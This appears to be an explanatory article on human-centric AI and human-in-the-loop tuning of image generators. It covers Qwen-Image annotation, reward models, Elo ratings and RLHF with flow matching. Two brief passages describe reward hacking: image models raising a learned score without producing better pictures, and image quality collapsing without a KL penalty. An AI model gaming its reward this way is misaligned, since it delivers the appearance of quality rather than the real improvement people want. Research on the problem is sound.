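# Human-centric AI and the human in the loop in large generative models

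## What "human-centric" and "human in the loop" mean for large generative models

Human-centric AI, also called human-centred AI, is AI designed and judged by how well it serves people's values, intentions and abilities. A system has a *human in the loop* when a person's judgement is a step in building or running it. Both terms often come up in discussions of large generative models, which learn from very large collections of text, pictures or other media and then produce new material of the same kind. These models depend on people to create the data they learn from, rate their results during development, type requests and catch failures. Image generators are a good main example because several developers have published how they tune them, sometimes including what they told their raters to look for.

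### One request, followed through

Suppose someone types "a doctor in a clinic, looking at a tablet" into Qwen-Image-2.0, a generative model that makes or edits pictures from a text request. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes most of how the model works.

The earliest human judgements come from photographers, designers and illustrators, who made pictures mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. The Qwen team collected such pictures with text describing them. Software then does nearly all the sorting. Eight automatic filters remove problem material, including corrupted files, duplicates, inappropriate content and images that do not match their text, and captioning software writes fuller descriptions. A later filter keeps the images that score as visually appealing, so a standard of beauty is applied before any rater sees a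 generated picture.

The next step is pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning. The training program mixes a picture with random noise in some proportion, and a neural network uses the mixture and the caption to predict which way to move to get back to the clean picture. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the first phase alone ran for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of at least 16,000 examples, for a total of more than ten billion predictions. After that, the network can start from pure noise and follow its own predictions in small steps until a picture appears. Different starting noise produces a different doctor from the same words. The standard version takes 40 steps and a faster one takes 4. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that the early steps, when almost everything is still noise, determine the layout, such as where the doctor stands and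 roughly where the tablet is. Both training and generation use a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

That exercise teaches the network what kind of picture goes with a caption, not which pictures are good, and many pictures are dull or badly lit. Post-training is the tuning that developers do afterwards to move the model towards what people want. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two forms of it among the drivers of recent progress: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected good examples, and tuning on people's preferences. The Qwen team used both. They fine-tuned the model for about 10,000 steps on images that had passed strict filters and manual curation. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a *reward model*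 to predict the score a person would give an image, and then train the image model to produce images that the reward model scores highly.

Xu and colleagues had annotators score images from 1 to 5 on quality (clarity, lighting, colour, texture) and on fidelity (sound structure, no telltale AI artefacts). They added a separate reward for portraits, with a scoring guide that concentrated on facial attractiveness and on realistic skin and hair. So a user who asks only for a doctor gets one whose looks the training has pushed towards what a group of annotators found attractive. The tuning as a whole pleased people on average. In public votes between anonymised pairs of images, the model's Elo rating, which is calculated from those votes, rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual scale, that gap means the tuned version should win about 61% of direct comparisons with the untuned one.

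Other developers collect these judgements differently. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), professional annotators compared five generated candidates for each image-editing request and picked out the best one and the failures. The reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) learns from votes between two images made from the same request.

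The user first appears at deployment, when the developer puts the model into service. Even then, the image model may never receive the user's own words. A language model, which the Qwen team calls the prompt enhancer, first rewrites a short request into a detailed one, and it tends to fill in what the user left open, such as lighting, materials and style. There can be a lot to specify. One test request that Xu and colleagues print describes a doctor in her mid-30s, with shoulder-length hair and thin metal glasses, in a bright clinic full of anatomical charts. The Qwen team trained the enhancer to restore missing detail to descriptions that software had deliberately made vaguer, then tuned it with automatic rewards for consistency and looks.

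The user looks at the result and keeps it, rewords the request, or gives up. Some of those reactions reach the developer. The Qwen team runs an automated cycle that collects failures and user feedback, identifies a likely cause for each, and sends it to one of three repair tracks. In the only manual step, people review and filter new training examples.

### Three senses of "human-centric"

Whether that process deserves the name "human-centric" depends on which sense one has in mind.

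One sense of "human-centric" comes from interface design. Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale, such as Sheridan and Verplank's from 1978, which runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) split the scale into two axes, automation and human control, and argued that designers should often aim high on both. High automation and low control suit an airbag because nobody could react in time. A piano is the reverse, and people play it to get good at it. A camera is high on both axes because it automates a great deal while its owner still feels in charge of the picture. Shneiderman also puts complex and poorly understood tasks in this category, including ones that call for creative decisions.

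Designers can automate too much or give people too much control. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on one sensor, did not appear in the user manual, and came with no training in how to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, such as driving drunk, which a breath test wired to the car's ignition would prevent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, treats over-automation and over-control as separate failures with different risks. Because the argument rests on cases like these rather than on measurements, the framework is more useful for classifying designs than for proving that combining high automation with high human control performs best.

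By this standard, a text box that returns one finished picture is over-automated for a working illustrator. A tool that also let the illustrator fix the pose, repaint only the tablet and keep the face would be much closer to the camera. But a forger could use the same controls to put a real politician's face on the doctor. The tool would still rate high on both automation and human control in Shneiderman's framework, but it would do badly in the second sense of "human-centric", the one governments use.

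In policy, "human-centric" describes a duty towards people in general, whether or not they operate the system. The European Commission's *Article 1* page says the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's preamble adds that AI should "serve as a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*). Neither passage sets a measurable standard. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, goes further in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024). Its list of human-centred values includes dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. It calls for a capacity for human agency and oversight, and for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission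 a system that risks causing undue harm. It also counts everyone affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder.

A service could respect people's rights and still do badly by Shneiderman's standard because it gives users very little control. For example, its owner might license every training picture, block forgeries and be able to shut the model down within minutes, but give users only one picture per request and no way to change it.

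The third sense is a research agenda. In *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) set three objectives for generative AI: aligning with human values, assimilating human intents and augmenting human abilities. The researchers, who came from several disciplines and from both universities and companies, chose these objectives through rounds of discussion among themselves, so the agenda reflects their considered priorities, not an empirical result.

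The three objectives form a pyramid, and the order matters:

- **Values** are at the bottom, because the other two are worth little if the system behaves unethically towards the people it concerns.
- **Intents** come next. The system has to capture what the user wants and then do it. Text alone often cannot express a visual idea, and many users have no settled idea when they begin. Adding controls helps up to a point, after which they overwhelm people.
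- **Abilities** are at the top. Chen and colleagues compare two systems that write computer code. OpenAI's Codex could produce working snippets, but on its own it might do little for a programmer who works in an ordinary code editor. GitHub's Copilot, with similar capabilities, sits inside the editor and lets the programmer choose between completing one line and completing several.

Values have to come before intents because some intents are bad. A model that faithfully carries out a request for fabricated news meets the second objective at the expense of the first. Chen and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a small business owner with no bad intent uses an image model to make cheap advertising art. The model has understood the owner's intent and extended the owner's abilities, but the artists whose work went into the model may have lost income that they think they had a right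 to. Chen and colleagues accept that a solution without trade-offs might not exist. Their pyramid puts values first but doesn't specify whose values take priority when two groups' values conflict.

### In the loop, on the loop, and AI in the loop

"Human in the loop" is similarly broad. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it to include human oversight mechanisms at any stage of a system's life, from data collection to use. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes the term as broad but notes that it often refers to interactive training, where a person's input improves the system.

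Sheridan and Verplank's old scale helps distinguish a human in the loop from a *human on the loop*, who watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so the human is in the loop. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, which puts the human on the loop. In practice, the two differ when the person does nothing. An image service that waits for a moderator to approve each picture stops if the moderator falls asleep, while one that publishes automatically as the moderator watches a feed keeps publishing.

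Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, instead distinguish systems by who makes the decision. They compare two systems in which a person and a program exchange information. In the first, software recommends videos and a person sometimes corrects it. The software takes the correction into account but still chooses what to recommend. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and software suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may still prescribe the steroids. Natarajan and colleagues keep "human in the loop" for the first system and call the second *AI in the loop*. Another difference is that the physician would still be treating the patient if the software were removed.

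The distinction affects how one should evaluate a system. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for the recommender but a poor one for the physician's software assistant, because even a very accurate warning doesn't help patients if physicians misread or ignore it. Evaluating the assistant requires looking at the whole process, including health outcomes. The concerns about trust also differ, since the recommender's builders must ask whether the people correcting it are competent and honest, while the physician needs to see why the software made its suggestion.

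An illustrator who generates twenty sketches, borrows the composition of one and paints the picture by hand has AI in the loop, whereas a person who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under finished pictures is a human in the loop. Natarajan and colleagues think that current foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) lend themselves more easily to the second arrangement, because they need little from people beyond oversight and feedback. They argue this from examples and did not run an experiment. They also think the two arrangements nest inside each other. This seems right for pictures, since a designer making a poster of a doctor can hand over the narrow job of filling in the wall behind the doctor, but not the decision about what the poster is for.

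### Is the label too vague to test?

"Human-centric" has so many meanings that it arguably rules nothing out. Torkamaan, Tahaei and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Human-Centered AI in User Modeling, Adaptation, and Personalization*, write that scholars differ on the definition and that no single framework covers the whole concept. Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, applies the label to a method for turning people's pairwise comparisons into numerical weights, and demonstrates it on film recommendations. This use is legitimate but has very little to do with fundamental rights. Work on generative AI itself is also patchy. Shi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *An HCI-Centric Survey and Taxonomy of Human-Generative-AI Interactions*, reviewed 291 papers on how people interact with these systems but deliberately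 left out how developers collect data and train models, so the human in their survey is essentially the user.

The complaint is valid when the label is used alone, but it is much weaker when a claim specifies which people are involved, at which stage, and what power they have to change the outcome.

"Human-centric" can refer to several groups of people. Chen and colleagues list six: those whose data trains the model, those who label and moderate the data, those who develop the model, those who build products on it, those who use it, and those who are affected by it. They say their agenda is mostly about the people whose data trains the model and the people who use it. Torkamaan and colleagues distinguish "human-centric" from "user-centric" because the first term also covers people who don't use the system but are affected by it. High user ratings are therefore not evidence about how the system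 affects non-users, such as an illustrator who loses a commission because of it.

Being in the loop at one stage of a model's development or use does not give a person influence at another. An annotator who scores portraits during post-training slightly influences every portrait the model later generates, but cannot stop any particular one. A user can discard a picture but cannot directly change the model.

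What power the person has is the hardest question to answer, and probably the easiest to fake. A decent check is what happens when the person disagrees. In the Qwen case, the developers decide how annotators' scores are collected and used. Xu and colleagues chose 1-to-5 scores over side-by-side choices after comparing the pictures that each method led to. They also set the weight of each reward model, giving the portrait reward more weight for portraits. The developers therefore hold more power than the annotators, whom the term "human feedback" brings to mind. A person can also formally have power and never use it. Yuen describes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation blindly, and an approver who never refuses anything adds little to the system.

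Applying the three questions to the claim that RLHF aligned Qwen-Image-2.0 with human preferences turns it into roughly this: annotators scored images during post-training, the developers decided how to combine those scores, and anonymous voters then preferred the results more often than before. Anyone can check that version, and the arena votes support it. It doesn't address whether the model serves the artists whose work is in the training data, or a user who wanted an ordinary-looking doctor.

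A sceptic could also reply that if the three answers supply all the meaning, the label "human-centric" is unnecessary. That is mostly true. The label is best read as a heading under which someone still has to supply the details, and even satisfactory details can leave the small business owner and the artist in conflict.

For an image model, the answers fall under five points of entry.

| Point of entry | Who | What they do | What they can change |
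|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People who made or appear in the training pictures; reviewers of new examples | Supply pictures; keep or discard examples | What the model has to learn from |
| Scoring | Annotators, public voters | Rate images or choose between them | The standard that tuning aims at |
| Training | Developers | Choose examples, rewards and weights | Every later picture |
| Steering | Users | Word, revise, select, repaint | One picture at a time |
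| Oversight | Testers, moderators, regulators | Check, correct or stop the system | Whether a picture or a model goes out |

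## How people's judgements of images are collected and turned into a score

Tuning an image model takes more ratings than people could give by hand, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a reward model on them to score everything else. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* comes from the company behind Arena, a public site where people vote between AI models. In the paper's main tuning run, the model produced 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds, and all of the roughly 173,000 images needed a score.

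### Choosing prompts and making candidates

The first step is to choose the prompts, the text requests from which the images are generated. Researchers used to test image models on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) objected that people mainly want image models for fiction, which can't be photographed, and collected prompts that users typed into a web app. Developers now mix sources. For the reward model described in *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), another Alibaba team, combined users' prompts with rewritten captions and with prompts that a language model built from sampled concepts, to cover tricky combinations of objects and attributes.

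An image model then makes several candidates for each prompt. Candidates from many models give the reward model a wide range of quality to learn from. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 16 models and added 57,759 attractive real photographs to mark the top of the range. *HPSv3++* (2026), a follow-up, took all six candidates for each prompt from one strong model, Qwen-Image. This is closer to tuning, when the reward model must rank images that one model made from one prompt. The reward model can also rank pairs with a big gap in quality correctly by using crude cues. *HPSv3++* suggests that relying on such pairs may encourage reward hacking, where the image model raises its score without making images that people find better.

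### What annotators do

The simplest task is to pick the better of two images. In their app, Kirstain and colleagues tried showing users four images, two images, and two images with the option of a tie. The version with ties had the highest user engagement and the most agreement between raters.

When an annotator chooses between two images, the choice alone doesn't show the reason for it. Suppose one picture of a doctor includes the tablet the user asked for but has waxy skin, and another is beautifully lit but has no tablet. Without guidance, annotators will probably disagree about which is better. Xu and colleagues set a strict order of priority for their pairs: match with the prompt, then distorted structure, then texture, then general appeal. Under that rule, annotators would choose the picture with the tablet. Images from strong models usually match the prompt and have no distorted structure,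 so most choices depended on texture and appeal.

Other teams ask about prompt fidelity and visual quality separately. The HPSv3++ annotators made one choice for fidelity to the prompt and another for looks. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), 249 annotators answered two yes/no questions about each image: whether it matched the prompt, and whether it was of good quality. The quality question was also meant to give annotators a separate way to mark down an ugly image, so that they would be less likely to say it didn't match the prompt.

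Ratings need more preparation than choices, because one person may give a 4 to an image that another gives a 3. Jin and colleagues wrote a guide covering four qualities (match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility), each rated on a five-point scale. An image with one or two subtle defects gets a 4, and one with obvious errors in the main subject gets a 3. The guide has 15 to 20 example images for every score on every quality, and the annotator looks for the examples closest to the new image. The annotator then compares images that share a prompt and a score, and raises or lowers their scores by half a point where they visibly differ.

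The reward model has none of this help. Jin and colleagues calculate that the example images alone would take up more than 300,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. The reward model also scores each image without seeing related ones for comparison, so it has to learn the standard from the finished scores.

Even a careful score doesn't show the developer what went wrong. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators clicked on each faulty spot in the image, and each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. They also marked the words of the prompt that the image had failed to follow, and gave four scores from 1 to 5. If the prompt asked for a doctor with a tablet, and the image showed a doctor with six fingers on one hand and no tablet, an annotator would click on the hand and mark the word "tablet". This is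 much more informative than a low score, but it takes more work per image, and the dataset has only about 18,000 images.

### Users, crowds and trained experts

Annotators have to guess what the person who typed the prompt wanted. Kirstain and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking outsiders to predict which image the original user had chosen. Outsiders scored 68.0%, where random guessing scored 56.8% (the marking gave half a point for some ties). PickScore, the reward model trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but they were comparing it with their own friends and colleagues, who knew nothing about the idea behind each prompt. With 500 test examples, the 2.5-point lead could also be luck, so the outsiders' poor score is the more useful result.

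Users are also hard to control. Kirstain and colleagues required a login, initially capped each person at 1,000 interactions, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

Developers who want consistent judgements about lighting or anatomy tend to hire specialists. Alibaba's *Wan-Image* (2026) trains aesthetic experts to annotate and monitors the quality of their work. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) used 80 professional annotators from art academies, who labelled images blind and under a triple-review procedure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) used 15 experts, who worked on 4K monitors in a controlled room and handled at most 30 images a day to avoid fatigue. At least three others reviewed each annotation. The experts were paid about $10 an hour and about $15,000 in total, which implies roughly 100 hours of work each.

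Ma and colleagues compromised by having artists set the standard and a larger group apply it. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass less than 1% of the time, but the test also excludes attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'.

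### Removing unreliable judgements

Some bad judgements still get through, so researchers usually ask several people about each pair and keep the pairs on which they agree. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. They report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the previous dataset in the series. Better annotators may explain part of the rise, but the new dataset also includes pairs that are easy to judge because they compare good photographs with the output of weak models.

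For HPSv3++, group leaders and then technical staff checked the annotators' work. Software then discarded any label where two automatic judges both disagreed with the human. The paper calls this rule conservative, but it removed roughly a third of the human labels, cutting judgements of prompt fidelity from 145,000 to 95,000 and judgements of looks from 164,000 to 117,000. One of the two judges was the older HPSv3, which the paper criticises for misjudging images from newer models. The filter may therefore have removed some of the judgements most needed to train the new reward model.

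*CropReward* (2026), a paper on cropping photographs, uses automatic judges more safely. Each photograph has 15 candidate crops, which make 105 possible pairs, and the dataset contains 106,995 pairs. Five AI models vote on each pair, and their level of agreement determines how many people look at it. The annotators don't see the AI votes. If the annotators disagree, an extra person reviews the pair, and every final label comes from a human.

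### Turning choices into a score

A choice between two images is not yet a score for either of them. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every image has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one image to the other:

P(first image preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If they are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that a person prefers the first image. Equal scores give 50%.

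The reward model is usually a vision-language model, meaning one that takes in both images and text, with a final layer that outputs a single number. Training goes through the human choices and repeats a few steps:

1. The reward model scores both images against the prompt.
2. The formula turns the two scores into a probability for the image that the person chose.
3. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose the first image and 1.17 if they chose the second.
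4. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the penalty smaller, which raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so Bradley–Terry scores show which image is better but not whether either is good.

Jin and colleagues also object that the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows (at a gap of 3 it is 0.05), so training can keep pushing two images' scores apart even when annotators thought the images nearly equal. Disagreement between annotators limits this, because if 69% of them choose the first image, the best-fitting gap is 0.8. But this limit is mostly lost when a dataset keeps only the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Jin and colleagues instead train the gap to match the difference in the annotators' ratings, so images rated 4.5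 and 3.5 should end up one point apart.

Ma and colleagues kept the pairwise approach but made it less sensitive to doubtful labels. Their reward model outputs a range of plausible scores for each image, given as a mean and a spread, and they average the formula over the ranges of both images in a pair. A wide spread pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so the model can give a hard pair nearly even odds.

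### Turning ratings into a score

The reward model can learn to predict annotators' ratings directly. This is *pointwise* training, as opposed to *pairwise* training on choices. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's score and the annotator's.

Xu and colleagues calculate the score by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. Having the model output a single rating would lose information. If the probabilities are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. The penalty is the squared difference between the score and the annotator's rating, so it is 0.01 if the annotator gave a 4 and 0.81 if the annotator gave a 5.

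The decimals are useful during tuning. Jin and colleagues point out that a model that writes out its answer may give a 4 to images worth 3.8 and 4.2, so the image model learns nothing from the difference. Their reward models predicted human preferences more accurately when they used the average instead of the written answer. The average doesn't show how the probability is spread, so an image with half the probability on 3 and half on 5 gets the same score as one with all of it on 4.

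### The Qwen comparison

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches using one dataset of choices between pairs of images and another of ratings. Both datasets drew images from the same pool of strong image models and focused on looks and texture. The researchers trained the same kind of vision-language model on each dataset, then used each resulting reward model to tune an image generator. They judged that the ratings led to finer texture and fewer artefacts, and adopted pointwise training for all their reward models of this type. They attribute the difference to ratings recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two is better.

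The published evidence is a set of example images for three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor). It doesn't show how often people preferred one result to the other. The annotators were also told to judge different things. Those who compared pairs had to put the match with the prompt first, while those who gave ratings considered only visual quality and structural soundness. Some of the advantage of ratings could come from that narrower question rather than from the format.

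The comparison is a reasonable basis for one team's decision but weak evidence for a general rule. The Arena researchers also got a large improvement by training on pairwise votes, though they used a different image model.

The finished Qwen system scores different qualities separately. For new images, prompt fidelity has priority because even a stunning picture is a failure if it shows the wrong thing. The reward model for fidelity checks the objects and their number, then attributes such as colour and size, then positions, then actions and poses. If the prompt asks for a doctor with a tablet and the tablet is missing, the image fails the first check, which caps its score at a low level however good the rest of the picture is. A second reward model scores aesthetics. The portrait reward model is trained on its own dataset and covers attractiveness as well as wrong finger counts, distorted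 features and unnatural proportions.

Editing needs different scores because the result must be judged against the original image. One reward model receives the original, the instruction and the result, splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements, and checks whether the edit met them. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes another that checks whether the parts the user did not ask to change have stayed the same. Xu and colleagues found that a vision-language model could miss small changes in a person's face, so they added a specialised model that compares facial identity.

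### Testing the reward model

The standard test of a reward model is to hide some human judgements from it and see how many it predicts. Jin and colleagues' larger model, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with the annotators on 89.6% of pairs. A smaller one, trained to reproduce the larger model's scores without writing out any reasoning, reached 88.6%. Before any training on annotations, the larger model got 74% of all pairs right, but 95% of those that people had rated more than half a point apart. This suggests that annotation mostly helps a model this strong to judge pairs with closer ratings.

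A reward model that accurately predicts judgements it was not trained on may still guide tuning poorly. The Wan-Image team found that accuracy on test data from the same annotation effort as the training data did not reliably show how well a reward model would guide tuning. They built a separate benchmark from more varied sources to choose between reward models. A more direct check is to tune an image model and ask people to judge the results. Jin and colleagues did this with 400 prompts and professional annotators who did not know which model had made which image. The percentage of prompts on which the tuned model did better was 41.3 points higher than the percentage on which it did worse.

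### The older datasets and what replaced them

Reward models for images became common in 2023. Until then the main measure of an image model was FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones and ignores the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine models and found that FID ranked them in nearly the opposite order to people (a correlation of −0.90), while the reward model PickScore ranked them in nearly the same order as people did (0.92).

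For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. Ranking is efficient because ordering six images gives 15 pairwise comparisons. In two months, the annotators produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The Human Preference Score (HPS) series, which led to HPSv3, also began in 2023.

| Dataset | Year | Who judged | Pairs |
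|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | Annotators | 137,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 2023 | Users of a web app | 584,000 |
| HPD v2 (for HPSv2) | 2023 | Annotators | 798,000 |
| HPD v3 (for HPSv3) | 2025 | Tested annotators; Midjourney users | 1.17 million |
| HPD v3++ (for HPSv3++) | 2026 | Annotators, with an automatic filter | 212,000 |
| Arena | 2026 | Public voters | About 5 million |

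The early datasets became outdated as image models improved. Their pictures came mostly from Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries, which often left out things the user had asked for. Most of the early scorers also built on CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image and a text correspond. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that this penalises rich images, because a short prompt can't describe everything in a detailed picture and each extra detail makes the picture correspond less closely to the text. In their tests, ImageReward scored the richer image higher than an ordinary one only 58% of the time, and PickScore did so 75% of the time. However, Ba and colleagues assumed that the richer image was better because it came from a more elaborate prompt and a newer model, and did not ask people to judge each pair.

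Newer reward models replace CLIP with larger vision-language models and learn from more recent pictures, but they also become outdated. Less than a year after HPSv3 appeared, the HPSv3++ paper reported that HPSv3 underrated some good images from newer image generators and gave high scores to some that were poor or off-topic. HPSv3++ predicted 86.7% of the human choices in HPSv3's dataset, 9.8 percentage points more than HPSv3.

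Commercial developers such as Alibaba now collect their own judgements for each task, but researchers still use the old public datasets. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, used the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs.

### The Arena reward model

Arena avoids the ageing problem by collecting anonymised votes continuously. The October 2026 reward model learned from about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. The researchers first removed careless voters and poor prompts. They also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images and added a little noise, so that the model would depend less on such superficial properties. The model produces a single Bradley–Terry score.

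To find out whether so many votes were necessary, the researchers took copies of the reward model from different points in its training and tuned the same image model, FLUX.2-dev, with each. They then measured how often the tuned model beat the original, where 0.5 would mean no improvement:

| Human preference pairs | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
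| 5.6 million | 0.642 |

More data helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000 pairs. The researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to pick the winners on 1,000 prompts, and they ran each version only once. Chance alone could move such a figure by 0.01 or 0.02, so the rise from 0.607 to 0.611 is little evidence of improvement.

A comparison with PickScore makes the value of the extra votes less certain. PickScore was trained on about a tenth as many pairs, all from 2023. When the researchers replaced the Arena reward model with PickScore and kept the rest of the tuning recipe the same, the win rate judged by Gemini fell from 0.642 to 0.581. But when a second AI judge, GPT-5.4, was used, the win rate was higher with PickScore (0.611) than with the Arena model (0.561).

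People voted on the final version of the tuned FLUX.2-dev, and its Elo rating was 69 points above the original's. This result supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the last five million votes contributed, because the recipe also included other rewards and a merger of two tuned models.

### What an Elo rating means

Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

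Expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A model with a lead of 69 Elo points is expected to win 60% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 400 is expected to win 91%. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, applied here to whole models instead of single images. One point on the Bradley–Terry scale equals about 174 Elo points, so the images scored 1.2 and 0.4 are about 139 Elo points apart.

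Ratings have margins of error because they come from a limited number of votes. The original FLUX.2-dev had 1,133 points, give or take 14, and the tuned version had 1,202, give or take 13. With the two margins combined, the tuned version led by about 50 to 88 points, which corresponds to 57% to 62% of votes between the two.

Like Bradley–Terry scores, Elo ratings have no natural zero and don't measure how much better the winning picture was. They also average over very different requests. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, gained 78 points overall from its tuning but 93 on 3D modelling. A 60% share for the tuned FLUX.2-dev means voters would still choose the original's picture about four times in ten.

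## How an image model is trained on the score

Once developers have a reward model, they still need a way to change the image model so that its pictures score higher.

RLHF began with control tasks. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained software agents to score well on that model. Language-model researchers later adopted the method. *ImageReward* traces this line of work from text summarisation to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

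RLHF is harder to apply to image models than to language models. The usual RLHF algorithms make high-reward answers more probable, so they need the probability of each answer. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. An image model produces a picture through dozens of denoising steps, and calculating the probability of the finished picture takes a lot of computation.

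Image requests also seldom have a correct answer that a program can check, as it would check a sum. For example, a program can't check whether a portrait looks natural. Counting objects is one of a few exceptions. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule in which the reward is 1 minus the counting error divided by the number requested, so a picture of three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. For most requests, developers have to rely on a reward model.

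### What an image model learns to predict

Most strong image models now use *flow matching*. During training, the program takes a clean image x₀, random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption c. It has to predict the *velocity*, which is the direction from the image to the noise:

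v = ε − x₀

The training loss is the squared difference between the network's prediction v_θ and the true velocity, where θ stands for the network's weights:

loss = ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

For example, suppose one value in the image is 0.8, the noise there is −0.4, and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the velocity is known, subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture recovers the clean value, since 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. The network receives only the mixture, which many different images could have produced, so its best prediction is the average velocity over the plausible images.

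To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves a little way against the predicted velocity:

x_(t−Δt) = x_t − Δt · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

With 40 equal steps, Δt is 1/40. Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict the noise instead of the velocity but are trained in much the same way.

### The aim of tuning

RLHF looks for weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

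average reward − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. β sets the weight of the KL penalty. For a flow-matching model, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocity the tuned model predicts and the velocity a frozen copy of the original predicts.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on pictures similar to those people judged. Without it, tuning can lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. The model reached 95% with or without the penalty, but its score on a separate automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. The penalty also made training slower.

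Four families of methods pursue this aim, or something close to it, and they need different things:

| Method | What it learns from | New images during training? | What the scorer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Scores of the model's own images | Yes | A score and its gradient |
| Diffusion-DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected images | Not necessarily | Nothing |
| Flow-GRPO | Groups of scored images, with the steps that made them | Yes | A score |
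| DiffusionNFT | Groups of scored images | Yes | A score |

### ReFL

A reward model is a neural network, so we can use calculus to find how the score would change if any part of the picture changed slightly. We can also find how the picture would change if any weight of the image model changed slightly. Combining the two gives the *gradient* of the score, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights. *ImageReward* introduced its reward model together with ReFL (reward feedback learning), which adjusts the weights in that direction.

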